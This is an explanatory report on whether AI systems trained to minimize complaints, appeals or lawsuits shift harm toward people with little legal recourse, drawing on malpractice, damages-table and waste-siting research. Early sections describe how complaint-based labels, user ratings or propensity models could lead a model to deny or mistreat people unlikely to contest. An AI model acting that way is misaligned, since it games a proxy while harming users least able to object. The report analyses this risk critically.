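# Liability-Minimizing AI and Whether It Shifts Harm Toward People With the Least Legal Recourse

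## What does it mean to minimize liability, and who has little legal recourse?

A liability-minimizing system is an AI system whose objective, training labels or feedback reward fewer or cheaper lawsuits, complaints, appeals or penalties. Organizations have ordinary reasons to build one, because harm is hard to measure, while every appeal and lawsuit leaves a record and a cost. The worry is that such a system may reduce complaints partly by letting harm fall on people who do not complain. Little research addresses this worry directly, and most of the relevant evidence comes from related fields, such as research on litigation, insurance and the siting of polluting facilities.

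A hypothetical health insurer uses a model to approve or deny claims for treatment. Patients can appeal denials, and every quarter the insurer retrains the model to reduce the number of successful appeals. That number can fall because the model wrongly denies fewer claims, or because it makes just as many wrong denials but to patients who will not appeal. The insurer cannot tell from the number alone which has happened.

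Liability is, strictly, legal responsibility for a harm, but this report also uses the word for what complaints, appeals and regulatory penalties cost an organization. Legal recourse is a person's practical ability to contest a harm and obtain a remedy through a complaint, appeal, regulator or court. A right that someone cannot afford to use adds little to it. The contest rate is the share of harmed people who formally complain, appeal or sue. Residual harm is the harm that remains after an organization takes the precautions it chooses. For the insurer, this means the wrong denials that the checking it pays for does not catch. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of the outcome people care about. The insurer's proxy objective is successful appeals.

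Expected liability is the probability that someone successfully contests a harm, multiplied by what that then costs the organization. Suppose the model wrongly denies two patients the same $2,000 treatment, and reversing either denial would cost the insurer $2,500, including the claim and the staff who handle the appeal. A patient with a 10% chance of appealing successfully represents an expected liability of $250, while a patient with a 2% chance represents $50, even though both have lost the same treatment. A drift of harm occurs when minimizing liability raises the share of residual harm that people with less recourse bear.

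Minimizing liability is not wrong in itself, and tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, relies on it. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that an AI developer who takes substantial precautions lowers both the risk of injuring people and its own exposure to lawsuits. But reducing harm reduces liability only to the extent that injured people can sue, and the article lists situations where they may be unable to. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Harms spread across many victims or several jurisdictions are also hard to litigate.

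### How a system comes to minimize liability

The most deliberate way to minimize liability starts with a litigation-propensity model, which predicts whether a claimant will hire a lawyer or sue. An organization might use the prediction harmlessly, to send difficult disputes to experienced staff. But once the prediction influences whether the claim is paid or how much the claimant is offered, the system is minimizing liability.

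Training labels can have a similar effect even when nobody forecasts a lawsuit. To teach a model to avoid bad decisions, a developer needs examples of them, and past complaints and penalties are the easiest to get. If a decision is labeled an error only when it drew a complaint, wrong decisions against people who didn't complain are labeled correct. When those people share features that the model can detect, such as age, language or type of insurance, the model learns to treat such decisions against similar people as correct.

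Reinforcement learning adjusts a model toward outputs that earn higher scores. When those scores come from user ratings rather than stored labels, training does not penalize a harmful answer if the user does not notice the harm or gives a good rating anyway. Conversations often contain clues about which users will do this, so training may reward a model for treating them differently.

Managers can also steer a product toward fewer complaints without giving any model that objective. If a company tries several versions and keeps whichever draws the fewest complaints, its choices will, over enough releases, have an effect similar to training. They will favour a longer appeal form, which discourages people from complaining, as readily as a more accurate model.

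Only forecasting lawsuits requires someone to have thought about who sues. Complaint-based labels, user ratings and the choice between versions need no intent, so an organization could shift harm toward people with little legal recourse without any document proposing it. All four routes are inferred from incentives, and whether they matter in practice depends on how much recourse differs from one person to another.

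### The steps between an injury and a remedy

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides the early life of a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means recognizing that an experience was harmful. The paper's example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and for years took their trouble breathing for granted. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only when the workers came to see their condition as a problem. Blaming means holding someone at fault, here the employer or the manufacturer. Claiming means raising the grievance with that party and asking for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute if the party refuses it or delays in a way the claimant interprets as resistance.

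According to Felstiner and colleagues, most people drop out at these early steps. They do not perceive an injury, or they perceive one but blame nobody, or they complain to friends but never to the party responsible. Small claims courts and waived court fees help people who have already reached a dispute. Felstiner and colleagues also raise the possibility that such measures add to the inequality they are supposed to reduce, if social position affects who gets that far.

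Automated decisions make it harder for people to name an injury. A person who receives a low settlement offer usually has no way to see what the same system offered others, and so can't tell that the offer is low.

People who make a claim still face what Kritzer's "developmental theory of litigation" describes as a series of stages and barriers on the way to a lawsuit. Finding a lawyer is a large barrier. Virtually every personal injury lawyer in the United States works for a contingency fee, as Nora Freeman Engstrom explains in Stanford Law School's *Are Contingency Fees Competitive?* The lawyer takes a share of whatever the client recovers, and nothing if the case fails. This lets people without savings sue, but the lawyer has to expect a recovery large enough to cover the cost of the case.

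That cost is high in medical malpractice. In *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System*, Shepherd (2014) surveyed malpractice lawyers across the country, and more than 75% said they reject over 90% of the cases they screen. Many of the rejected cases may have had no merit, but over half of the lawyers would refuse even a case they were almost certain to win unless they expected damages of at least $250,000. For less certain cases, most wanted $500,000. Shepherd used a survey tool and contact lists from Jackson Healthcare, a company with its own interest in the malpractice debate, though contingency fees do give lawyers a financial reason to set such minimums.

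To win, an injured person must prove that the defendant's conduct caused the injury. With AI, this may mean tracing the harm through a developer, a business that adapted the model and another that deployed it. According to *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024), companies can also place a person "in the loop", nominally supervising the system, and then point to that person's mistake when something goes wrong. Sellers also use contracts to limit their liability and disclaim warranties, and customers accept these terms before any injury has occurred. An arbitration clause can further protect the seller by moving disputes from court to a private arbitrator and, often, barring customers from joining a group action. This can matter a great deal for small losses, which may be worth pursuing only as a group.

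Collecting comes last. Years can pass between filing a claim and a final judgment, and a defendant can pay no more than it has.

### Who drops out

The following studies measure differences in legal recourse. They are indirect evidence because none of them involves an AI system, and an algorithm might or might not exploit those differences.

The broadest American survey is *The Justice Gap* (2022), published by the Legal Services Corporation, the largest funder of civil legal aid for low-income Americans. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked more than 5,000 adults in late 2021 about civil legal problems such as debt, housing and health care. The table compares households at or below 125% of the federal poverty level with those at or above 400%. "Substantial" problems are those that respondents said affected them very much or severely.

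| | Low income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Sought legal help, all problems | 19% | 18% |
| Sought legal help, substantial problems | 25% | 32% |
| Got no help or too little, all problems | 93% | 90% |
| Got no help or too little, substantial problems | 92% | 78% |
| Confident of finding a lawyer they could afford | 45% | 73% |

Overall, income made almost no difference to how people handled their problems. But when the problem was serious, better-off people sought help more often and were more likely to get enough of it, while for poorer people the seriousness of the problem hardly changed the chance of getting enough. The figures for better-off people's serious problems are based on only 320 problems, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction. The survey remains the latest of its kind. Legal Services Corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026) still relies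 on it, and reports that legal aid groups turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask them for help.

Income played a smaller role in California's figures. Residents sought legal help for 18% of their civil legal problems in 2024, down from 32% in 2019, with little variation between income groups, according to Law360's *More Californians Face Legal Issues, But Get Less Help*. The type of problem seems to have mattered more. Households received help with 40% of immigration problems, according to the State Bar of California's *2024 justice gap study shows growing unmet legal needs*.

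Surveys of this sort depend on people recognizing that they have a problem. Malpractice research avoids this because doctors can identify injuries from hospital records whether or not the patient complained. *Do the poor sue more?* (Burstin, Johnson and colleagues, 1993) used about 31,000 hospital records from New York State to identify 51 patients who had filed malpractice claims. It matched each with five similar patients who had not, taking into account whether they had been injured. The odds of having filed a claim were about a fifth as high for poor patients as for other patients, and about a tenth as high for uninsured patients. Race and gender had no independent association with claiming. With only 51 claimants, the estimates are imprecise, and the plausible range for poor patients is 0.03 to 0.8 times the odds for other patients. Even the top of that range is below one, so the results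 don't support the common belief among doctors that poor patients are more likely to sue.

Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the exercise on 14,700 records from two less litigious states. Reviewers found 161 injuries due to negligence, and 97% of them led to no claim. The researchers compared 109 negligently injured patients in Colorado who had not claimed with 256 people who had. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of not having claimed were seven times as high for people aged 75 or over as for adults under 45. They were about three and a half times as high for patients on Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and for poorer people, as for the privately insured. Low income was also associated with not claiming, but that result was not statistically significant.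 Minor injury was strongly associated with not claiming.

Studdert and colleagues trace much of this pattern to lawyers' fees. Lost earnings make up a large part of a malpractice award, so a retired or unemployed patient can expect a smaller award, and a lawyer has less reason to take the case. The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the comparison, which is that the people who claimed had not necessarily suffered negligence. Reviewers found no negligence in 14 of the 18 claims that the team could match to records.

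Despite that last figure, a system trained on malpractice claims could learn a good deal about harm. *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* explains that negligent injuries are rare, so even a small rate of mistaken claims among everyone else will outnumber the valid ones. A patient who suffers a negligent injury is still more than 20 times as likely to claim as one who does not. Complaints are an attractive proxy objective because they provide information about harm, but they provide less about harm to the old and the poor.

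### Why income and race are poor substitutes for recourse

The main evidence against assuming that poor people rarely bring claims comes from New York City. Courts there require lawyers on contingency fees to file a statement whenever a case ends, even if the client never sued or recovered nothing. *Contingent Fees and Access to Justice* (Helland and Klerman, 2024) uses these statements from 2003 to 2013 to compare zip codes, and shows higher claim rates in poorer areas. The average was 3.55 claims per 1,000 residents, and each additional $10,000 of median household income was associated with 0.335 fewer, a drop of nearly a tenth. For recoveries above $100,000, the drop was only about 2%. Areas with more Black and Hispanic residents also had higher claim rates at a given income, mostly for smaller claims.

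Helland and Klerman conclude that contingency fees have at least partly solved the problem of access in injury cases, and they dispute the malpractice findings directly. But their data count claims per resident, while the contest rate is measured per harmed person. If one neighbourhood has 40 injuries and 4 claims per 1,000 residents, and another has 15 injuries and 3 claims, the first has more claims, but its injured residents are half as likely to make one. Poorer New Yorkers are injured more often, and the article finds that accident rates explain part of the gap in claims. It measures accidents by car collisions and accidental deaths, which are little help in estimating negligence in hospitals. The studies that start from medical records are therefore the better guide on malpractice, though they are small. For injury claims in general, the New York data are a good reason not to assume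 that poor people don't make claims.

The type of case may explain much of the disagreement. Nearly two thirds of the New York claims brought in $20,000 or less, so lawyers there were willing to handle small cases, while most of Shepherd's malpractice lawyers would not consider one worth ten times as much. Recourse also depends on legal rules. People injured on the roads in Britain have become far less likely to claim since the country changed its compensation rules for whiplash in 2021, according to APIL's *The Justice Gap*. APIL is an association of claimants' lawyers and has a stake in the issue, but the example shows how recourse can fall for a whole class of victims whose circumstances have not changed. The same person may have good recourse against a careless driver and very little against a benefits agency, or against a company whose contract requires arbitration. Even a wealthy applicant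 has no recourse if she never learns that a model has scored her.

### The hypothesis in testable form

The hypothesis is that when an organization gives liability more weight in a system's objective, and all else stays equal, people with less recourse bear a larger share of the remaining harm. Total harm may still fall. Suppose the insurer's wrong denials fall from 100 to 60 after retraining, while those affecting low-recourse patients fall from 50 to 45. Fewer of these patients are wrongly denied, but their share of the wrong denials has risen from 50% to 75%, so harm has drifted toward them.

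Confirming it takes three facts. One is how much harm each group suffers, including harm that nobody contests. Random re-review can measure this by having experts check a random sample of decisions, contested or not. The malpractice researchers did much the same with hospital records. Complaint records and the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, can't measure it because they leave out everyone who stayed silent.

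Researchers also need to measure how much recourse each group has in the setting being studied. The natural measure is how often people in each group contest comparable harms. Income or race can substitute for that rate only where someone has checked that they correlate with it.

The last, a causal link to the objective, is the hardest to establish. Helland and Klerman note that poorer people live in less safe neighbourhoods and do more dangerous work. An investigator who finds more harm among people with little recourse may therefore have found only a disparity that existed before the system was introduced. The cleanest test is to run the same system on the same cases under two objectives and compare who bears the remaining errors. One objective would penalize errors found by random re-review, and the other would penalize only the errors people contest.

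## Why would minimizing liability move harm, and when would it not?

With a small change, economists' standard model of how liability affects safety predicts that harm will shift. *Liability for accidents* (The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, 2008) describes an injurer, such as a driver or a polluting firm, that chooses how much to spend on care. More care makes an accident less likely, and the social goal is to minimize the total of spending on care and expected harm. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for every accident, even if it was careful. Its costs then equal society's, so the level of care that minimizes its own costs is also best for society.

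This assumes that every victim recovers the full loss. In practice, most never make a claim. *Multiplication Effect of Legal Insurance* (2016) cites an estimate that victims pursue legal recourse in barely one accident out of ten. If that fraction were the same for everyone, firms would take too little care, but the shortfall would be the same for everyone. Harm shifts toward people who claim less often than others when the firm can act on the difference.

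The reasoning below applies to any organization that minimizes liability, whether or not it uses AI. It describes an incentive but does not establish whether real systems follow it.

### How a firm divides its care

Suppose a firm serves several groups of people and decides how much care to take with each. It spends xᵢ on care for each person in group i. The probability of harming that person is h(xᵢ), which falls as spending rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The contest rate is pᵢ, and Dᵢ is the average cost to the firm of a contested harm, including the contests that the firm wins. For each person, the firm minimizes

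xᵢ + pᵢ·Dᵢ·h(xᵢ)

which is the cost of care plus expected liability. One more dollar of care adds $1 to this total and changes expected liability by pᵢ·Dᵢ·h′(xᵢ), where h′, the slope of h, is negative. At the minimum the two effects cancel out, so 1 + pᵢ·Dᵢ·h′(xᵢ) = 0, which rearranges to

−h′(xᵢ) = 1/(pᵢ·Dᵢ)

The left side is the reduction in risk from the last dollar spent on care. The firm keeps spending until that reduction saves it exactly one dollar of liability. If pᵢ·Dᵢ is $3,200, the firm stops once another dollar would lower the risk by less than 1 in 3,200. If pᵢ·Dᵢ is $400, it stops at 1 in 400, when a dollar of care still prevents eight times as much harm as in the first case.

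The social optimum has the same form, with the person's true loss Lᵢ in place of pᵢ·Dᵢ, so that −h′(xᵢ) = 1/Lᵢ. The firm reaches it only if pᵢ·Dᵢ equals Lᵢ. When few people contest and a contested harm costs the firm about what the person lost, the firm takes too little care with everyone, and the least care with the people who contest least.

The difference in risk between the groups depends on the shape of h. In one convenient case, each dollar of care removes the same fraction b of the remaining risk. Then −h′ = b·h, and the firm's condition becomes h = 1/(b·pᵢ·Dᵢ). As long as the firm spends something on both groups, risk is inversely proportional to pᵢ·Dᵢ. For example, if the firm's expected cost per injury is one-eighth as high for one group as for the other, that group faces eight times the risk.

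Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, analyze a closely related problem in which injurers sometimes escape liability altogether, in some cases because their victims don't sue. The chance of escaping works like a proportional cut in damages, as pᵢ does in the formula above, and it weakens the incentive to take care in every type of accident they consider.

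Negligence law doesn't necessarily solve this problem, even though it demands reasonable care toward everyone and a firm that provides it owes nothing. A careless firm often has to pay only for the harm its carelessness added, not for accidents that would have happened even with reasonable care. Excluding those accidents lowers the firm's total liability but doesn't change how much each dollar of care saves, so the firm stops spending on care at the same point as it would under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan conclude that, with this causation requirement, negligence law does no better than strict liability when victims fail to sue.

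### Two groups of patients and 1,000 reviews

The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. An insurer has 1,000 claim files from each of two groups of patients. Its automated system wrongly denies 10% of the claims, and careful human review lowers this to 2%. Patients contest 40% of wrongful denials in group A and 5% in group B. Each contested denial costs the insurer $8,000, and its staff have time to review 1,000 of the 2,000 files.

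If staff review 500 files from each group, each group has 60 wrongful denials, 10 among the reviewed files and 50 among the rest. Group A's patients contest 24 and group B's contest 3, so the insurer faces 27 contested denials and $216,000 of liability. If staff instead review all of group A's files and none of group B's, wrongful denials fall to 20 in group A and rise to 100 in group B. Group A's patients then contest 8 and group B's contest 5, and the insurer's liability drops to $104,000.

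The insurer has more than halved its liability, but the total number of wrongful denials is 120 under either plan. Group B's share of them has risen from 50% to 83%. Contested denials have fallen from 27 to 13, which could also happen if the system had become more accurate.

A review prevents the same amount of harm in either group, so an insurer that cared only about harm could divide the reviews however it liked. But one review saves the insurer 0.08 × 40% × $8,000 = $256 in group A and only $32 in group B. With a gap that large, the insurer would favour group A even if reviews prevented much more harm in group B. Suppose the system wrongly denied 30% of group B's claims, and review still lowered this to 2%. Reviewing group B would leave 120 wrongful denials in total, and reviewing group A would leave 320. The insurer would still choose group A, because its liability would be $184,000 instead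 of $328,000. Here, minimizing liability moves harm and also makes the total far higher than necessary.

The limit of 1,000 reviews forces the insurer to choose between the groups. If it can buy as many reviews as it wants, it compares the price of each review with the $256 or $32 that the review saves.

| Reviews | Wrongful denials, group A | Wrongful denials, group B | Contested | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
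| 1,000, split equally | 60 | 60 | 27 | $216,000 |
| 1,000, all for group A | 20 | 100 | 13 | $104,000 |
| No limit, $20 each | 20 | 20 | 9 | $72,000 |
| No limit, $50 each | 20 | 100 | 13 | $104,000 |
| No limit, $300 each | 100 | 100 | 45 | $360,000 |

If reviewing a file costs $20, the insurer saves money by reviewing every file, and harm doesn't shift. At $50, only group A's files are worth reviewing. At $300, the insurer reviews nothing, so both groups are equally unprotected. Harm shifts only when a review costs between $32 and $256, because reviewing then saves the insurer money on people who contest but not on people who don't.

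Higher liability can therefore also remove the drift. At $50 a review, the insurer would begin reviewing group B's files if a contested denial cost it more than $12,500. Damages multipliers, which raise awards to make up for victims who never claim, rest on the same reasoning. Cheaper review would also work, and AI could make it cheaper. So the hypothesis that more weight on liability pushes harm toward people with less recourse holds only over a range, and a large enough weight would reverse the effect.

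### When the harm stays where it is

Harm moves only if the contest rate multiplied by the cost of a contested harm differs between groups. A group that contests half as often, but whose contested cases cost twice as much, receives the same care as everyone else. Older victims of malpractice are at a disadvantage on both counts, because they rarely claim and have few lost earnings to recover.

The firm must also be able to tell the groups apart before it decides how much care to take. If the insurer could not tell anything from a file about whether the patient would contest a denial, it could use only the average contest rate of 22.5%. Each review would then cost $50 and save an expected $144, so the insurer would review all 2,000 files, which would protect group B.

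AI seems most likely to matter here because a claims manager may have only a vague idea of who appeals, while a model trained on past appeals can learn to predict it. When an organization can review only a limited number of files, even a weak prediction is enough to decide which goes first. This follows from arithmetic and isn't evidence of how often organizations use predictions this way.

Finally, harm shifts only if the firm can take more care with one group without doing the same for the other. Suppose the insurer could buy a better model that lowers wrongful denials from 10% to 6% for everybody. Each group would have 40 fewer wrongful denials, and contested denials would fall by 18 in total, saving the insurer $144,000. Group A accounts for $128,000 of that saving, so most of the financial incentive to buy the model comes from its challenges, but group B gets the same improvement.

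Many software improvements reach every user because one model serves them all, but this only partly protects people with little legal recourse. The insurer will not pay more than $144,000 for the better model, even if the 80 denials it prevents would cost patients far more. A single model can also respond differently to different people, so using the same product does not guarantee the same care for everyone.

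### Why some injuries cost less than others

So far the two groups have differed only in how often they contest, but the cost of a contested harm can also vary, because courts try to compensate victims for lost earnings. Injuring someone with a low income therefore usually costs less. Children have no earnings record, so American courts have often relied on statistical tables of wages, life expectancy and years of work, some of which separate people by race and sex. Jennifer Wriggins, a law professor reviewing research on the practice for Jotwell in 2019, reported that race-based tables were still routine when the victim had no earnings history.

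In *Biased Damages Awards*, Dominioni (2018) uses average American incomes from 2015 to show how much the tables can matter. He multiplies each group's average by 35 years of work to estimate what a two-year-old in that group would have earned.

| Child | Average yearly income | Estimated lost earnings |
|---|---|---|
| White boy | $60,448 | $2,115,680 |
| Black boy | $38,846 | $1,359,610 |
| White girl | $36,275 | $1,269,625 |
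| Black girl | $30,710 | $1,074,850 |

By this estimate, injuring the Black girl costs about half as much as injuring the white boy. The calculation does not discount future earnings and assumes that every group works for the same number of years. It also covers only earnings, and including medical costs and compensation for pain would make the total awards less unequal in percentage terms.

Such differences can affect who receives care. Avraham (2015), in *Torts and Discrimination*, imagines a school-bus company that serves boys' schools in white neighbourhoods and girls' schools in Black neighbourhoods. It has some modern buses and some older, less safe ones, and its drivers vary in skill. The manager wants to halve the cost of accidents, and the staff suggest sending the best drivers and safest buses to the white boys' schools and the worst to the Black girls' schools. The company would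 then pay less for accidents even if it had just as many as before. The buses and drivers correspond to the insurer's 1,000 reviews, except that here the groups differ in D instead of p.

The legal literature calls this targeting, which means redirecting the risk of accidents, without necessarily wanting to injure anyone. Avraham uses a delivery company to distinguish two forms. The company might drive more slowly through white neighbourhoods, which changes its level of care, or send more of its trucks through Black neighbourhoods, which changes where it is active. A firm can also reduce its activity by withdrawing from people whose injuries would be expensive. *Torts and Discrimination* (Avraham and Yuracko 2017), the published article that followed Avraham's draft, traces these incentives to the three kinds of table and proposes a change in how courts calculate damages.

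The incentive can put different people at risk depending on which damages make up most of the liability. Another of Avraham's examples is a company that makes breast and chin implants and has a limited budget for testing them. Because women's expected earnings are lower, the company has a reason to test breast implants less. But women also live longer, which raises awards for future medical treatment and pain. If those awards make up most of the company's liability, it has a reason to test breast implants more. Damages can also fall as an injury becomes worse. According to Hylton's *Tort Damages and Discrimination*, a defendant can argue for lower compensation for emotional suffering if the victim can no longer perceive what he has lost.

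The tables are good evidence that injuring some people costs less than injuring others, but only indirect evidence that companies respond by protecting those people less. Avraham looks for evidence of such targeting and acknowledges that it is hard to prove without an incriminating internal document. His closest example is a 2005 Walmart memo that proposed adding physical tasks to all jobs to discourage unhealthy applicants, but it concerned the cost of employees' health care, not injuries to the public. He also points to racial disparities in medical care, pollution and exposure to lead paint, which fit the theory but have other plausible causes. He notes that bad publicity, boycotts or social norms might restrain companies, but the model leaves these out.

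### A ruling against ethnicity-based damages

Jack Weinstein, a federal trial judge in New York, rejected the use of ethnic statistics to lower a child's damages in *G.M.M. v. Kimpson* (2015). The boy had absorbed lead dust in a Brooklyn apartment. He was not yet four at trial, so much of the award depended on how far he would have gone in school if he had stayed healthy. His father had a bachelor's degree and his mother a master's, but the landlord's economist based his forecast on Hispanic men in general, of whom 13.1% had at least a bachelor's degree and 2.1% at least a master's.

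Weinstein ordered both sides to base their estimates on the boy and his family. The landlord's economist then estimated the lost earnings at $2,509,542 if the boy would have completed a bachelor's degree, and at $1,384,776 if he would have stopped after high school. More than $1.1 million depended on what the jury believed about his education. The jury awarded $2,005,000 in total.

Weinstein held that reducing damages because of a victim's ethnicity violates the constitutional rights to equal protection and due process. His opinion also quotes the legal scholar Martha Chamallas on incentives, who wrote that landlords have less reason to remove lead paint "because it is cheaper to injure poor minority children".

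The decision did not address tables based on sex, because the boy's mother had suffered no injury herself, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Evidence about the family also helped this boy because his parents were well educated. The same approach would produce a smaller award for a child whose parents had left school early, so a landlord could still pay less for poisoning the children of poorer tenants.

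Yuracko and Avraham (2018), in *Valuing black lives*, also argue that race-based tables are unconstitutional, but they accept that truly race-neutral awards would require much more radical changes to the tort system. Dominioni explains that courts in France, Italy and England already do without race-based tables, though English courts still make some use of sex-based ones. Reforming the tables would narrow the differences in D, but injuring people with low earnings would still cost less as long as damages depend on income.

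### Is it efficient to protect some people less?

There is an economic argument that firms should take less care with people whose injuries cause smaller losses. If damages measure losses accurately and everyone sues, a firm's expected liability to each person, pᵢ·Dᵢ, equals that person's loss, Lᵢ, and a firm that spends less on protecting people with smaller losses does what is socially optimal.

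Avraham opposes the practice but sets out the argument for it in detail. Two children are alike except that one is a white boy and the other a Black girl. If either loses a leg, the medical costs and suffering amount to $1 million. Lost earnings add $1 million for the boy and $500,000 for the girl. A better bus driver would lower the risk of the injury from 0.3% to 0.2%, which is worth $2,000 to the boy and $1,500 to the girl. If the better driver costs an extra $1,800, the boy gains by paying for one, but the girl would be better off with the ordinary driver and $1,600 in cash. On this view, courts that insist on equal safety make her buy something she values at less than its price. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue more generally that governments should help disadvantaged people through taxes and transfers and keep tort law focused on efficiency.

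But the girl gets the worse driver without getting the $1,600. The company keeps the savings unless competition forces it to lower its fares. A government could compensate her through the tax system, but the company's plan doesn't ensure that it will. Avraham adds that tax systems have inefficiencies of their own, so a transfer that works in theory may be a poor substitute for protection in practice.

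People who receive less protection sometimes gain from the arrangement. Responding to Hylton, Avraham describes an obstetrician who earns $300,000 and pays $150,000 for liability insurance. A poorer neighbourhood can offer only $200,000, but if its residents accept a lower legal standard of care, insurance there might cost $20,000. The doctor would keep $180,000 instead of $150,000, and the residents would have an obstetrician they could not otherwise attract. The example depends on the residents getting something in return for the extra risk, whereas the girls on the bus get nothing.

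Critics also dispute that the tables measure losses accurately. Avraham notes that a 39-year-old man will live 36 more years on average, but that about two thirds of such men will live between 22 and 50 more years. This is a weak argument for combining the tables, since individuals vary just as much within a combined group. Avraham also finds that a few extreme cases do not generally explain the differences between men's and women's averages. His stronger argument is that the tables describe the present and do not forecast change. A girl injured at the age of two would have worked decades later, when women's wages and careers might be quite different.

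Even an accurate forecast of wages may be a poor measure of what someone has lost, because some of the wage gap results from discrimination. An employer who expects women to leave may train them less, which gives them less reason to stay and seems to confirm the expectation. If courts base damages on the resulting wages, they treat the effects of discrimination as though the victim had less to lose. Avraham argues that courts should instead estimate what people would earn in a market without discrimination. He concedes that accidents are too rare for damages awards to affect children's education much, though workers might avoid dangerous jobs if their employers had little reason to protect them.

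Dominioni objects to using willingness to pay because what people will pay to avoid a risk depends on what they can afford. Asking how much money they would need to accept the risk often produces a higher figure, and their wealth does not limit the answer. Dominioni also argues that group averages can influence parts of an award that should not depend on earnings, because judges who start from a low number tend to stay near it.

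Another reply is that people value equality itself. Kaplow and Shavell accept that such preferences count toward social welfare. If most people think a girl's leg deserves as much protection as a boy's, lost wages understate the social cost of injuring her. The efficient level of care may therefore be more equal, but how much more is unknown because, as Avraham admits, nobody has established how much weight equality should have against other costs.

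The disagreement becomes sharper when firms can predict whom they will injure. In Kaplow's analysis, precise damages are useful only if injurers can anticipate them. A driver in an unfamiliar town doesn't know who might step into the road, so the driver will take the same care whether a court later calculates that person's exact earnings or uses an average. A company planning its routes can anticipate the difference and act on it. Defenders of the tables see this response as the benefit of accurate damages, while critics see it as the harm. AI systems that predict a victim's likely damages would let more firms plan this way.

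Hylton disagrees with critics who blame economics, often targeting the Hand Formula, a test under which a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. He points out that even if a rule ignored the cost of precautions and made everyone pay for the injuries they cause, drivers would still have less reason to be careful where damages were lower. He attributes the problem to compensatory damages, and doubts that excluding race from their calculation would solve it, because socioeconomic status is much harder to exclude. He raises the possibility of valuing a child's future the way financial theory values options, which would account for how widely a life can vary, but he and Avraham both see unresolved questions in that idea.

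The formula supports Hylton on this point, since the firm's choice depends on p and D whatever legal philosophy produced them. It also shows that the efficiency argument could justify little of the drift, because that argument supports differences in D that reflect real differences in loss, not taking less care with people because they are less likely to sue. In the insurer's case, patients in both groups lose the same treatment. Even if a wrongful denial costs a patient only $2,000, a $50 review prevents an expected $160 of loss, so leaving group B's files unreviewed is inefficient by the standard that defenders of targeting use.

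## Do polluting facilities go where opposition is weakest?

Waste companies have long had reason to care which neighbourhoods will oppose them, because opponents can cost them money by delaying a permit, going to court or persuading a city council to change the zoning. The expected-liability model predicts that a company will look for a neighbourhood less likely to fight back when that is cheaper than building a safer plant. Decades of census data show who lived near the sites that companies chose.

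This evidence is an analogy, because people rather than AI systems picked the sites. Residents can also block an incinerator before it harms them, whereas most complaints, such as a patient's appeal of an insurance denial, seek a remedy afterward. But a waste company and an insurer can both save money by leaving harm with people who are less likely to contest it.

### Discrimination, money or weak opposition

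Hamilton (1995), in *Testing for environmental racism*, studied companies' plans to expand commercial hazardous waste facilities in the United States between 1987 and 1992. The zip codes where companies planned to add capacity averaged 25% nonwhite, compared with 18% for areas without a net expansion. Hamilton tested three explanations. Polluters or politicians might discriminate against minorities, residents with less money or education might be willing to pay less for clean surroundings, or companies might expect lower costs in communities that are less likely to organize against a facility.

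The explanations predict different patterns. If companies were simply discriminating, they would avoid white neighbourhoods even when nonwhite ones were no cheaper and no less likely to object. Race would then still predict where companies expand after accounting for income, education and political activity. If companies were avoiding opposition, political activity should predict where they expand, and race should add little to the prediction.

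A community's ability to resist is hard to observe, because the places that companies avoid never receive a proposal to protest against. Hamilton therefore used voter turnout as a proxy. Voting and protesting both take individual effort for a shared benefit, so a place where many people vote may also be better at running a campaign. *The Political Economy of Environmental Justice* (Banzhaf, 2011) recounts that companies were more likely to expand where turnout was lower. Hamilton concluded that differences in how likely communities were to act collectively best explained the companies' choices.

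The result supports the idea that companies avoid opposition, and suggests how a racial gap can arise even if nobody chooses sites by race. But voter turnout is a rough measure of the ability to resist, since it also varies with age, education and how long people have lived somewhere. Expanding a plant is also a different decision from opening one, because the company already owns the land and knows its neighbours.

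### Advice on finding people who won't resist

No one can tell from turnout figures what a company intended. Avraham noted that targeting is hard to prove without an incriminating document, and a 1984 report comes close to being one. The California Waste Management Board had hired Cerrell Associates, a Los Angeles consulting firm, to study opposition to plants that burn rubbish for energy. Developers had planned 43 of these plants in the state, and most had run into problems. According to the activist newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, the report became widely known only about three years later, when the *Los Angeles Times* wrote about it.

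Energy Justice Network's *Cerrell Associates' Environmental Discrimination* reprints the report with a preface by campaigners. Cerrell sent questionnaires to the projects' planners, interviewed engineers and public relations officers, and reviewed surveys about landfills, power stations and other unpopular facilities. It concluded that young or middle-aged, college-educated liberals were the most likely to fight a facility. Older people, people with no more than a high school education and believers in the free market were the least likely. Income, occupation, party and membership in community groups were weaker indicators, and the profile did not include race.

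Cerrell then used the profile to advise developers on choosing sites. It said they should look at who lived within one, five and ten miles of each candidate site. They could rate the sites by their residents, giving age, education and political outlook more weight than income or party. It also said that no middle- or upper-income neighbourhood should be within five miles of the chosen site. Cerrell observed that all groups tended to resent these facilities, but that better-off people "possess better resources to effectuate their opposition". Developers who followed this advice would be choosing sites partly by how little recourse the neighbours had.

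Cerrell had doubts about its own profile. Its survey of Californian projects found no sign that rural communities were more willing to accept a plant, and it warned developers to expect opposition in poor areas too. Living within a mile of the site mattered more to opposition than any personal trait. Cerrell preferred heavy industrial areas with few homes nearby, which would reduce the number of people exposed as well as opposition. It also urged developers to involve residents early and let them change or reject the plan, as Long Beach had done.

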